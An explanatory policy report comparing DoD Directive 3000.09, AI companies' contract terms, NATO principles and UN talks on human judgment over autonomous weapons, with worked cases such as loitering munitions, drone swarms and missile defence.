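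This argument is partly right, because a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link cannot depend on a distant data centre, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting a weapon that acts alone. But the argument rules out only one way of building such a weapon. Transformer cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic rejected OpenAI's premise because networks can connect drones on a battlefield to cloud data centres, and armed forces will want to keep that connection whenever they can. The Atlantic's writer described the distinction between cloud and edge as more a matter of degree than a firm boundary.

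The directive's definition also counts against OpenAI's argument, because it depends on whether an operator intervenes, not on where the software runs. An OpenAI model in the cloud could pick out a vehicle and send its position to a drone, and a small program on the drone could then steer it into the vehicle. If no operator chose the vehicle, and if the data centre counts as part of the weapon system, the system would have selected and engaged a target by itself. The cloud-only condition also applies only to this contract, and OpenAI could agree to different terms in the next one.

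OpenAI and DoD have shown that they can write firmer language. On March 2, 2026, they added a rule that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and specified that this includes surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sellers. The published update made no similar change to the weapons clause.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also described the company's principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". Responsibility is easier to ensure than control, because a commander who decided to send a weapon can be responsible for its strike even if the weapon chose its own target.

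### Google and the other suppliers

Google reached its agreement with DoD for classified work in late April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the agreement allows DoD "all lawful use" of Google's Gemini models. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which credits The Information, quotes the parties' agreement that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control".

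Google's clause demands more of the human than OpenAI's in some ways. It requires control as well as oversight, whether or not a government rule does, and it explicitly requires human oversight of target selection. But its "should not" is weaker than the "will not" in OpenAI's contract. Google's contract also apparently does not define "appropriate", and eWeek reports that it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". If DoD considered a quick glance at a screen appropriate oversight, Google could disagree but not stop the operation.

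Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Axios reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That is a fair reading of "should not" as reported, though a lawyer would want to see the whole contract before agreeing that the sentence has no legal force.

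Google's public wording is weaker still. In its statement on the deal, quoted by 9to5Google, the company opposes autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight" and does not mention "control". In 2024 Google still promised in its general principles that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control", but it now promises "appropriate human oversight", in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Oversight is weaker because a person can oversee a system without directing it, by watching what it does and stepping in when something looks wrong.

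The reported contract and the statement both accept autonomous weapons if there is enough oversight. Axios therefore overstates the conditional limits set by Google and OpenAI when it describes them as a shared red line of "no AI for autonomous weapons".

Like Anthropic, Google gives more detail in its rules for civilian customers. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk fields unless a human supervises them. Its examples of these fields include employment, healthcare, finance and housing, but no military ones.

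A company can also turn down work that its contract would allow. Google pulled out of the drone-swarm prize challenge in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The decision applied to one project and gives no assurance about how DoD will use Gemini.

There is even less public evidence for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI gave DoD broad access for classified work, as OpenAI and Google did, but the wording of any condition on weapons is not public. Amazon's published terms for Claude pass on Anthropic's usage policy, so the requirement for customers who use Claude through Amazon comes from Anthropic.

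Meta has had less practical control than the others, because it let customers download its Llama models and run them on their own servers. The Llama licence banned military uses until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Meta could sue a customer that broke its terms but could not switch off a copy the customer already had.

### Why the companies loosened their terms, and why Anthropic kept a limit

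Meta's exception was one of several such changes. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public policy but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. That summer Anthropic made its first exceptions for intelligence agencies. On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI and Google had both accepted contracts that allowed all lawful uses.

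Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions for DoD, but its public policy listed more kinds of weapons work in November 2026 than in April.

The companies give similar reasons for working with the military. In 2025, according to Fortune, Google said that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. OpenAI points to adversaries that are building AI into their own forces. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to use AI to defend themselves, and he accepts that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

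Amodei's objection is therefore about timing. He argues that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that supplying them for that use would endanger American troops and civilians. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the following day, gives only this reason for the weapons limit. Anthropic refuses mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the objection to surveillance, because they would make surveillance more effective.

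Anthropic has not said in its statements what error rate, test or type of target would change its mind if its claim about the technology went out of date. Transformer suggests what the evidence might look like by comparing weapons with Waymo's driverless cars. The cars needed years of driving data and repeated evaluation under human supervision, and they still work only in areas that Waymo has carefully mapped. General-purpose models have had no comparable training or testing for battle. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with DoD on research to make them more reliable, and that DoD did not accept.

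Amodei also raised an objection that better accuracy alone would not resolve. Without proper oversight, he wrote, nobody can rely on fully autonomous weapons to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, and the guardrails they need "don't exist today". The directive reflects a similar concern with judgment, and DoD could reply that its senior review and testing rules are such guardrails. In his statement, Amodei does not mention the directive or explain what those rules lack.

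## What do NATO and its members require?

NATO has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Its members have agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI, but these let each country decide how much human judgment a use of force requires. The lack of a shared standard has mattered more since 2025, when NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and supports targeting. Officers from different countries can now use recommendations from the same software while following different national rules.

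### What "judgment and care" applies to

NATO defence ministers endorsed six principles in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle of responsibility and accountability is closest to the directive's language. Under it, members commit that AI applications "will be developed and used with appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" for them.

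The directive requires weapons to allow human judgment "over the use of force", whereas NATO's "judgment and care" applies to developing and using AI in general. The principles cover "all types of AI applications", so the same sentence applies to software that schedules lorry repairs and software that ranks targets. A member could follow it by choosing training data carefully and testing the product well, but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a person must approve a strike.

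DoD had used nearly the same words in its 2020 ethical principles for AI, which HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) lists among the more prominent national sets. DoD's version calls for its personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's sentence does not mention personnel, so the judgment could belong to a commander, an operator or the engineer who built the system.

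Governability is more about oversight during use. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, though that ability helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

The reliability principle may be the hardest for a language model to meet, because it requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. A general-purpose model has no defined use until a customer gives it one. A headquarters following the principle would test the model on summarising reports, then test it again before letting it propose targets.

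In October 2022, NATO ministers endorsed a plan for autonomous systems that dealt more directly with the use of force. In its public summary of the plan, NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and commits to aligning with guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that states had adopted at the United Nations in 2019. One of those guiding principles, like a similar one of OpenAI's, requires that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but not that they exercise judgment in making them. The plan's goals also included a "shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems", so the allies apparently did not have one in 2022.

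NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. NATO released only a summary at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary keeps the strategy's six principles and adds plans for an alliance-wide network of testing facilities, which should be able to assess whether an application can be used in line with those principles. It identifies two problems directly relevant to commercial models, accountability in human-machine teams and the governance of civilian products in military settings, but proposes no rule for either. It does not address human judgment over the use of force. It is more definite about generative AI, stating that it is vital for NATO to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

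In 2025, NATO leaders endorsed a plan to get new technology into allied forces within 24 months. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), the plan is meant to help members commit resources and "accept risk".

### Who checks that members follow the principles?

The principles are political commitments that do not replace any national or international obligation. The 2021 strategy describes them as a baseline for members, some of which already had their own principles. Members apply the NATO principles through their own laws, orders and procurement.

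Each NATO member nominates one person to the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO (2022) describes the board as a forum that produces toolkits and shares good practice. Its published remit gives it no power to investigate a member or rule that one has broken a principle. Within NATO's organisation, the people who run AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. National armed forces can choose to use the board's tools. In the remit, NATO also warns the board against raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

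The board's most important planned product was a certification standard, which would turn the principles into checks that a project could pass or fail. Work began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of that year. NATO's own projects were to comply with the standard "once issued". NATO's public timeline, updated on November 9, 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, lists the meeting that started the work but no completion. NATO may have finished a standard without announcing it, but an unannounced standard would do little to build trust among soldiers, companies and citizens, as the public standard was meant to do.

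A company that relied on NATO's principles instead of writing its own conditions would therefore gain little. OpenAI's contract at least refers to a directive backed by tests and named officials.

### How British policy compares with the directive

National rules can be more specific than NATO's. Since 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence accepts that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand.

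"Involvement" is a weaker requirement than the directive's "judgment". The operator in the 2018 American paper who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike is still involved. The British wording is stricter in another respect, because it requires the involvement itself, while the directive's central standard concerns a weapon's design.

"Context-appropriate" can be read as broadly as "appropriate", and both countries count decisions made before launch toward the requirement. A British and an American officer could probably send the same drone on the same mission and each satisfy their own country's policy. They would be less likely to give the same written account of the human's role if asked later.

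### Whose terms apply to NATO's Maven?

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys technology for the alliance, completed the purchase of an AI-enabled warfighting system from Palantir on March 25, 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting, intelligence, planning and faster decisions among the system's purposes, and large language models among its tools. It does not give the contract's terms.

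NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026, and NATO has accredited it for its classified network. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes a platform that can support any AI model, and names models from the French company Mistral and from Meta, with more planned. NATO has not published which versions of these models it uses or for which tasks.

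American forces also use Maven, but with a different choice of models. In March 2026 a US Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in their Maven system because of DoD's decision on Anthropic (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Two officers who both use Maven may therefore be working with different models under different terms.

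Mistral's usage policy, in force since November 2025, prohibits content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, such as "weapons development, military and warfare". But the policy does not apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open-source models. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes the American colonel in charge of NATO's Maven as saying that it keeps "NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres". If the Mistral models run there too, the ban on military content does not apply to them.

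In its separate terms for use on customers' own infrastructure, Mistral AI requires anyone who uses its audio products to comply with the usage policy. Under a literal reading, a staff officer might be allowed to use a text model to summarise a strike plan but not a voice model to read the summary aloud. A negotiated contract would presumably remove this inconsistency.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business," according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy to make those choices than a supplier does, and that Mistral's own responsibility is to choose its customers. Mistral has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, and defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of its revenue. Mensch's position is close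 to the one DoD wanted Anthropic to accept.

Meta reaches a similar result by making exceptions to its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids "military" and "warfare" uses. It had already exempted US agencies when it extended access for national security work to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and European Union institutions. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) says the countries that deploy AI are responsible for using it ethically and lawfully, but he does not require human oversight.

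Meta's list includes NATO, but the 2025 announcement did not name Poland. A Polish officer can therefore use Llama at a NATO headquarters but might fall under Meta's ordinary ban on military use back in Warsaw. Meta said it would consider adding countries and may have done so since.

Neither Mistral nor Meta has published a requirement for human oversight that clearly applies to NATO's Maven. Any such requirement would have to come from the unpublished contract with Palantir, NATO's own procedures or the officer's national rules.

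### When an ally acts on another country's recommendation

Suppose an American headquarters uses a Google model to rank targets and passes the list to a Dutch officer, who orders an attack on the first target. Google's contract is with DoD, so it places no duty on the Dutch officer, and neither does Directive 3000.09. The officer must follow Dutch law and orders, the law of war, and any rules of engagement the coalition has agreed. The officer can't excuse an unlawful attack by saying the list came from an ally.

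Whether Google's condition of "appropriate human oversight and control" is met could still depend on what the Dutch officer does. If the list went straight to an autonomous weapon used by Dutch forces, and the Dutch officer were the only person to look at it, DoD might argue that this officer supplied the oversight, since the reported wording does not specify whose personnel must do so. Google would have no contract with the Dutch forces through which to ask how carefully the officer looked at the list.

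The officer may also not know which model produced the list, how DoD tested it or what conditions its maker attached to its use. NATO's principles call for traceability and clear human responsibility, but do not divide that responsibility between the country that produced a recommendation and the country that acted on it. A coalition should settle this beforehand by marking which recommendations came from a model and requiring the receiving force to check the underlying intelligence. NATO has not published such a procedure for Maven.

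The issue will probably arise in practice. When NATO bought its version of Maven, a representative of its military headquarters told Janes (2025) that the system was already in use in nine member countries.

### The draft rules in Geneva

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which continue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, could produce a common standard for the use of force. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The December version of the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word American diplomats have long preferred, with "control", which they resisted in 2016.

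According to ThePrint, the draft applied this requirement to systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. The directive's definition includes only "select" and "engage". If the draft covers only weapons that do all three, it could arguably exclude a weapon that attacks objects already identified by a separate system. The draft would not cover software like Maven as long as a person chose the target.

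By July 2026 the draft also contained four specific measures for putting judgment and control into practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, urged states to keep that level of detail. It also supported a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. But in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it criticised two omissions:

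- The draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The American directive allows them after senior review.
- Negotiators had removed a rule limiting the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then and a protected object by the afternoon, and the weapon might not register the change.

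The experts adopted their report by consensus in early September, and their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the report requires human control and judgment to ensure compliance with the law and describes how people are to exercise them. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

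Russia could accept the report while insisting that each state should choose its own forms of human control. That suggests the requirement leaves governments about as much discretion as the word "appropriate" does in the directive.

On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasised the aim of regulation, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, emphasised that states had not committed to binding rules. Both are fair, because the experts now have a text to work on and a date, but no instruction to produce a treaty.

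NATO's members did not act as a bloc. Belgium and six other countries proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the effort failed, and activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement or hold out for a weaker clause on human judgment.

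## For which weapons do the company and military tests give different answers?

The company and military tests differ most clearly on a weapon that finds its own targets. DoD's directive permits such a weapon with DoD's approval, but Anthropic's limit forbids it. The tests agree on many other weapons. For example, a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a gunner satisfies the directive and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for DoD. Diplomats in Geneva may need until 2028 to agree on new wording, but DoD and its suppliers have to apply the existing texts to weapons they are building now.

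The table applies the texts to three weapons. It assumes that a company's model makes any choices the weapon makes by itself. The swarm has two rows because the answers depend on how it behaves once its target scatters.

| Weapon | What the directive calls it | Senior review | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's clause | What NATO's principles add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence with a human supervisor | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed to defend a base, ship or vehicle; perhaps needed for a national shield | Allows it | Allows it | Tests for this use, and a way to switch it off |
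| Loitering munition hunting any vehicle of one class | Autonomous | Needed | Forbids it | Allows it if DoD approves the weapon | Tests on that class of vehicle and terrain |
| Swarm attacking the selected tanks after they scatter | Semi-autonomous | Not needed | Allows it | Allows it | A record linking each tank to the operator's selection |
| Swarm searching for similar tanks after the formation scatters | Autonomous | Needed | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it unless DoD approves the swarm as autonomous | A person clearly responsible for the new targets |

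### Missile defence and the Golden Dome argument

US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx defensive gun since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. In that mode, nobody approves each shot. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, finds human judgment in the commander's decision to authorise the gun and the operator's decision to switch modes. Because the gun defends a crewed ship against objects rather than people, the directive doesn't require senior review.

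Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration plans to place partly in space, fits that exemption less clearly. The exemption covers "local defense" of installations and of vehicles or ships with people aboard. The weapon can be away from what it defends, so basing interceptors in space doesn't disqualify them, but a city is not obviously an installation. Unless DoD interprets "installation" broadly, senior officials would have to approve the interceptors. They would also have to approve them if no operator could stop an engagement in time, because the system would then not count as operator-supervised.

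Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, connects the quarrel with Anthropic to this project. He took over DoD's AI work in August 2025 and read the existing contracts. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he recalled that Anthropic's contained 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on planning strikes. During three months of talks, he presented the company with scenarios. In one, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the military has 90 seconds to act. Interceptors in orbit must tell warheads from decoys, and no person could see, target and shoot in time. In another, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers sleep, and a laser could shoot them down automatically.

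The two sides dispute how Anthropic answered the missile question. Michael says the company conceded that it might make an exception here, but told DoD to "just call me every time something happens" that required one. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract language allowed missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

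Michael's own wording is less damning than the version Albergotti heard from the administration's side. It could mean that DoD should call to negotiate the next unforeseen exception, which is an ordinary thing for a supplier to suggest, or that DoD should ask permission while missiles are in flight, which would be absurd.

Anthropic was not refusing missile defence by the time the talks broke down. In a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael recalled the company granting exceptions for the missiles and the drone swarm. According to Albergotti, Amodei repeated at a February 24 meeting with Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. Michael objected to having to ask for exceptions at all, since nobody could predict every use DoD might have for AI over the next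 20 years.

That is a fair objection to a contract that permits uses one at a time. But the directive exempts four categories of weapon from its senior review, including supervised defences much like the base laser in Michael's example. Since DoD could describe those defences in general terms, a contract could have permitted them in general terms too.

The two tests differ in how they treat a weapon that nobody foresaw. Under the directive, it goes to three DoD officials who can approve it, whereas Anthropic's terms would forbid it until the company agreed to change the contract. Michael did not want DoD to need that agreement, and careful drafting would not have removed the need.

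The missile scenario is still a good test of any rule that requires a person to take part in every engagement, because such a rule depends on the person having time to contribute. Within 90 seconds, sensors have to detect the missile, software has to sort it from the decoys, and an interceptor has to reach it. An operator might have time to press a button but hardly any to think. The rule is also meant largely to protect people, for instance by letting someone notice that a supposed troop carrier is an ambulance, but a warhead in space carries no people and cannot surrender. SecurityWeek reports Michael's view that an automatic response would be low-risk because it would happen in space against "something that's trying to get you". This reasoning works less well for the laser, since friendly or civilian aircraft may fly near a base.

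Whether Anthropic's limit needed an exception for missile defence depends on how the limit is described. Amodei's public statement covers weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", which a supervised system does not do. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) describes the limit as covering weapons that "fire without human involvement", which Phalanx arguably does in automatic mode. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit, records that the company's usage policy for DoD always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", and shooting down an uncrewed missile is not lethal in the usual sense. Sources on Anthropic's side told Albergotti that the company had offered a carve-out from "otherwise prohibited weapons", so at least one draft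 may have been broad enough to need an exception.

OpenAI's clause applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the directive does not require human control for a supervised defence. OpenAI refuses to install models on hardware in the field, which would keep them off the interceptor but not out of a command centre on the ground. NATO's principles would call for tests in this particular use and a way to disengage the system. They also call for a well-defined use, which missile defence can meet more easily than most military tasks.

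The scenario may have had little to do with any planned use of Claude. Engineers normally write dedicated software to tell a decoy from a warhead, and a general-purpose language model would be an odd choice for a job that must be done in seconds.

### A munition that hunts for a class of vehicle

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator releases one over a valley with instructions to destroy any mobile missile launcher of a certain model. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, naming a type of vehicle does not count as selecting a target, so the munition is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. Adding a supervisor would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

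Some existing drones come close to this case. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a target after losing their data link, but a person had already selected that target. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U as an autonomous munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control.

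Anthropic's limit would keep Claude out of the launcher-hunting munition. A source told CBS News that Amodei did not want Claude used for "final targeting decisions" without any human involvement, which suggests that a person must help choose the actual vehicle. DoD could object that a human was not out of the loop entirely, because a person chose the model of launcher, the valley and the moment of release. But somebody decides to launch every weapon, so the limit would forbid nothing if that decision were enough.

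Brian Cox, a retired army lawyer, takes an even broader view of human involvement in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*. Cox discusses C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and argues that humans "truly make the targeting decision" because its software applies the judgment of the engineers who worked out what counts as a threat. The software's criteria did come from people, but the argument does not help much with the munition over the valley, because an engineer who wrote a recognition program two years ago knows nothing about the lorry now on the road.

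Unlike Anthropic's limit, OpenAI's clause does not apply to the munition if DoD's senior officials approve it, because no provision of the directive then requires human control. Of OpenAI's restrictions, only its broader public red line would still cover the munition.

NATO's reliability principle would also require tests on this kind of vehicle in this kind of terrain. Its principle that a system can be switched off is harder to satisfy once the enemy has jammed the radio, so the munition would need a built-in timer and boundary. The directive is more explicit about those than NATO's principles are.

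A weapon that looks for pickup trucks is much riskier than one that looks for missile launchers, because civilians drive pickups, but both have the same label under the directive. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are easiest to imagine working well on a "cleaner" battlefield, for example against ships and aircraft, and considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest systems to build and test. DoD's reviewers must check how a weapon's design and the plan for using it deal with risks to things that are not targets, so they could approve the weapon that looks for launchers and reject the one that looks for pickups, while Anthropic's limit would forbid both.

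### A tank formation that scatters

Noah Tan's July 2026 article for Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The swarm starts out as a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator has selected that particular formation. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may search for them individually, even within the area it was sent to, and thinks doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

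The operator's selection should still cover the tanks as long as they have been tracked. An operator who selects a formation of ten tanks has selected those ten, even if they later drive into separate woods. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each one and passes its position to the swarm, the swarm is still attacking what the operator chose.

Without that tracking, a drone can only find a tank of the right model in roughly the right place and infer that it came from the formation. The tank might belong to another unit, or its crew might have abandoned it. The swarm would in effect be targeting any tank of that model in the area, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive. The original selection should not cover those attacks.

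The operator approved an attack on vehicles in open ground, but one of them, a tank the swarm has been tracking, may now be parked beside an occupied farmhouse. It is the same target, but the operator's estimate of civilian harm is out of date. The Department of Defense's text requires weapons to keep to "relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intended, as well as to limits on time and area. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask an operator. The swarm should therefore send the operator a picture of the farmhouse or, if it has lost its link, leave that tank alone.

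Engineers have to settle most of this well before the brigade launches the drones. If they program the drones to look for similar tanks when a formation disperses, the swarm has an autonomous mode, and DoD must send it to senior review even if it spends most of its time in semi-autonomous mode. The directive also requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations, to ensure that nobody uses a weapon exempt from review outside its exemption unless DoD has specifically approved that use. A commander who told a semi-autonomous swarm to find whatever tanks it could, without that approval, would be breaking the directive.

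A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense rule, since dropped, limited drones that lost their link to targets that an operator had "previously selected". The rule would not have settled Tan's question, because it is hard to decide whether the operator had selected these particular tanks.

Anthropic's limit allows the swarm to pursue the tanks being tracked, because a person chose them. If the swarm searches for similar tanks, it is choosing the vehicles itself, as the munition over the valley does, so the limit probably forbids it. DoD would have a better argument here than with the munition, because an officer picked out a real formation rather than a type of vehicle.

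This may also be the only one of the three cases where OpenAI's clause forbids something. The directive requires an operator to keep control over target selection in a semi-autonomous weapon. If a swarm that DoD had approved only as semi-autonomous began choosing new tanks as targets, a model would arguably be directing an autonomous weapon where policy requires human control. But the directive already forbids that use, and if DoD approved the swarm as autonomous, neither the clause nor the directive would forbid it.

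NATO's principles do not settle whether the attack may continue. They call for traceability and clear human responsibility, so a force following them ought to record which tanks the operator selected and who is responsible for any others the swarm attacks. Tan notes that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on a scattered tank.

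### Approving a system and approving each use

The directive mostly regulates the design, testing and approval of weapons. Once DoD has approved an autonomous weapon, commanders may use it within the limits of that approval without anyone deciding on each target. Anthropic's limit depends on whether a person took part in selecting or engaging the target each time.

That person would be a member of the armed forces, not an employee of Anthropic. The two were confused in the argument over Golden Dome. A rule that DoD must telephone Anthropic would give the company a role in the operation, but a rule that an officer must approve each target would not. According to Axios, Hegseth told Amodei that no company could object to individual use cases. Amodei has said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations.

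Horowitz makes the best case for approving weapon systems rather than each target. He considers an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where jamming has cut all communications. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz argues that this involves the same human decisions as firing today's AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, and differs only in having a smarter seeker. Requiring a person to approve each target would demand more than armed forces expect of many weapons they already use, and would make the weapon depend on a radio link that the enemy will try to cut.

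Unlike approval in the moment, testing also shows how often a system is wrong. Engineers can run a recognition program on thousands of images and measure how often it mistakes a bus for a launcher. An operator looking at one blurred picture cannot know that error rate, and may be worse at the task than the software. A testing standard also applies to every supplier, so the rule stays the same when DoD changes models.

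The AIM-120 comparison is limited because a pilot who fires at an aircraft ahead has a good idea of what the missile will meet in the next minute, while an operator who releases a munition to circle for hours does not. In Tan's example, the situation changed within 20 minutes. The approach also depends on the review being strict. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that DoD can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and DoD has published no results that outsiders could use to judge it.

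The case for involving a person in each use of a weapon is strongest when the weapon relies on a general-purpose model. In an email to Michael on January 15, 2026, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer may well understand these better than its customer does. Testers can check a radar-homing drone against a library of signals, but they cannot list everything that a language model might misread in a night's intelligence reports. Drones in a swarm that all use the same model may also make the same mistake at once. A person who looks at each target might catch an error that the testers did not anticipate.

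This safeguard works only if the person actually looks, and Anthropic cannot check whether they do. The court found that the limit was purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how DoD used its model.

A person adds more at the moment of attack if the situation could have changed a lot since the last human decision, and if many harmless objects resemble the target. Little changes in the 90 seconds before a warhead arrives, and few harmless objects look like one. Much more can change while a munition spends an afternoon above a road used by civilians, and many more harmless objects there could resemble its target. DoD's reviewers can treat these weapons differently, because "appropriate" judgment lets them require a human decision for each target with one weapon and not with another. Anthropic's limit is the same for both, so the company can adjust it only by negotiating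 exceptions, as it did for missile defence.

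## At which step of the targeting cycle is a target selected or engaged?

American doctrine spreads target selection across several steps. Analysts propose a target, staff officers check it, a commander puts it on a list for attack, and someone with the right authority approves the strike. Engagement comes near the end and covers little more than ordering the attack and carrying it out. Directive 3000.09 and Anthropic's limit for DoD both use the phrase "select and engage". The phrase suits a loitering munition, which may do both within seconds, but it is harder to apply to a headquarters, where different people may do them days apart.

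The main American targeting manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018), available in the Pentagon's public Freedom of Information reading room. Joint manuals are due for revision within five years of signature, so staffs may now use a newer edition. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* is also public, but ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which all the services share, has restricted distribution.

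The joint manual defines a target as something that performs a function for the enemy and that planners are considering "for possible engagement or other action", so calling a bridge a target doesn't mean that anyone has decided to attack it. "Selecting and prioritizing targets" is part of the manual's definition of targeting as a whole, not the name of one step within it.

### The six phases of a planned attack

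Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. Suppose the enemy flies from an airfield that depends on one fuel depot. The cycle would run as follows:

1. The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, sets objectives and priorities. One objective might be to ground the enemy's aircraft.
2. Analysts study what those aircraft depend on and develop individual targets, including the depot. Staff then check the targets and put them in order of priority.
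3. Specialists work out which weapons or other means could disable the depot, and what else each of them might damage.
4. The commander approves, rejects or changes the prioritised list. Staff assign forces to the targets and issue orders.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

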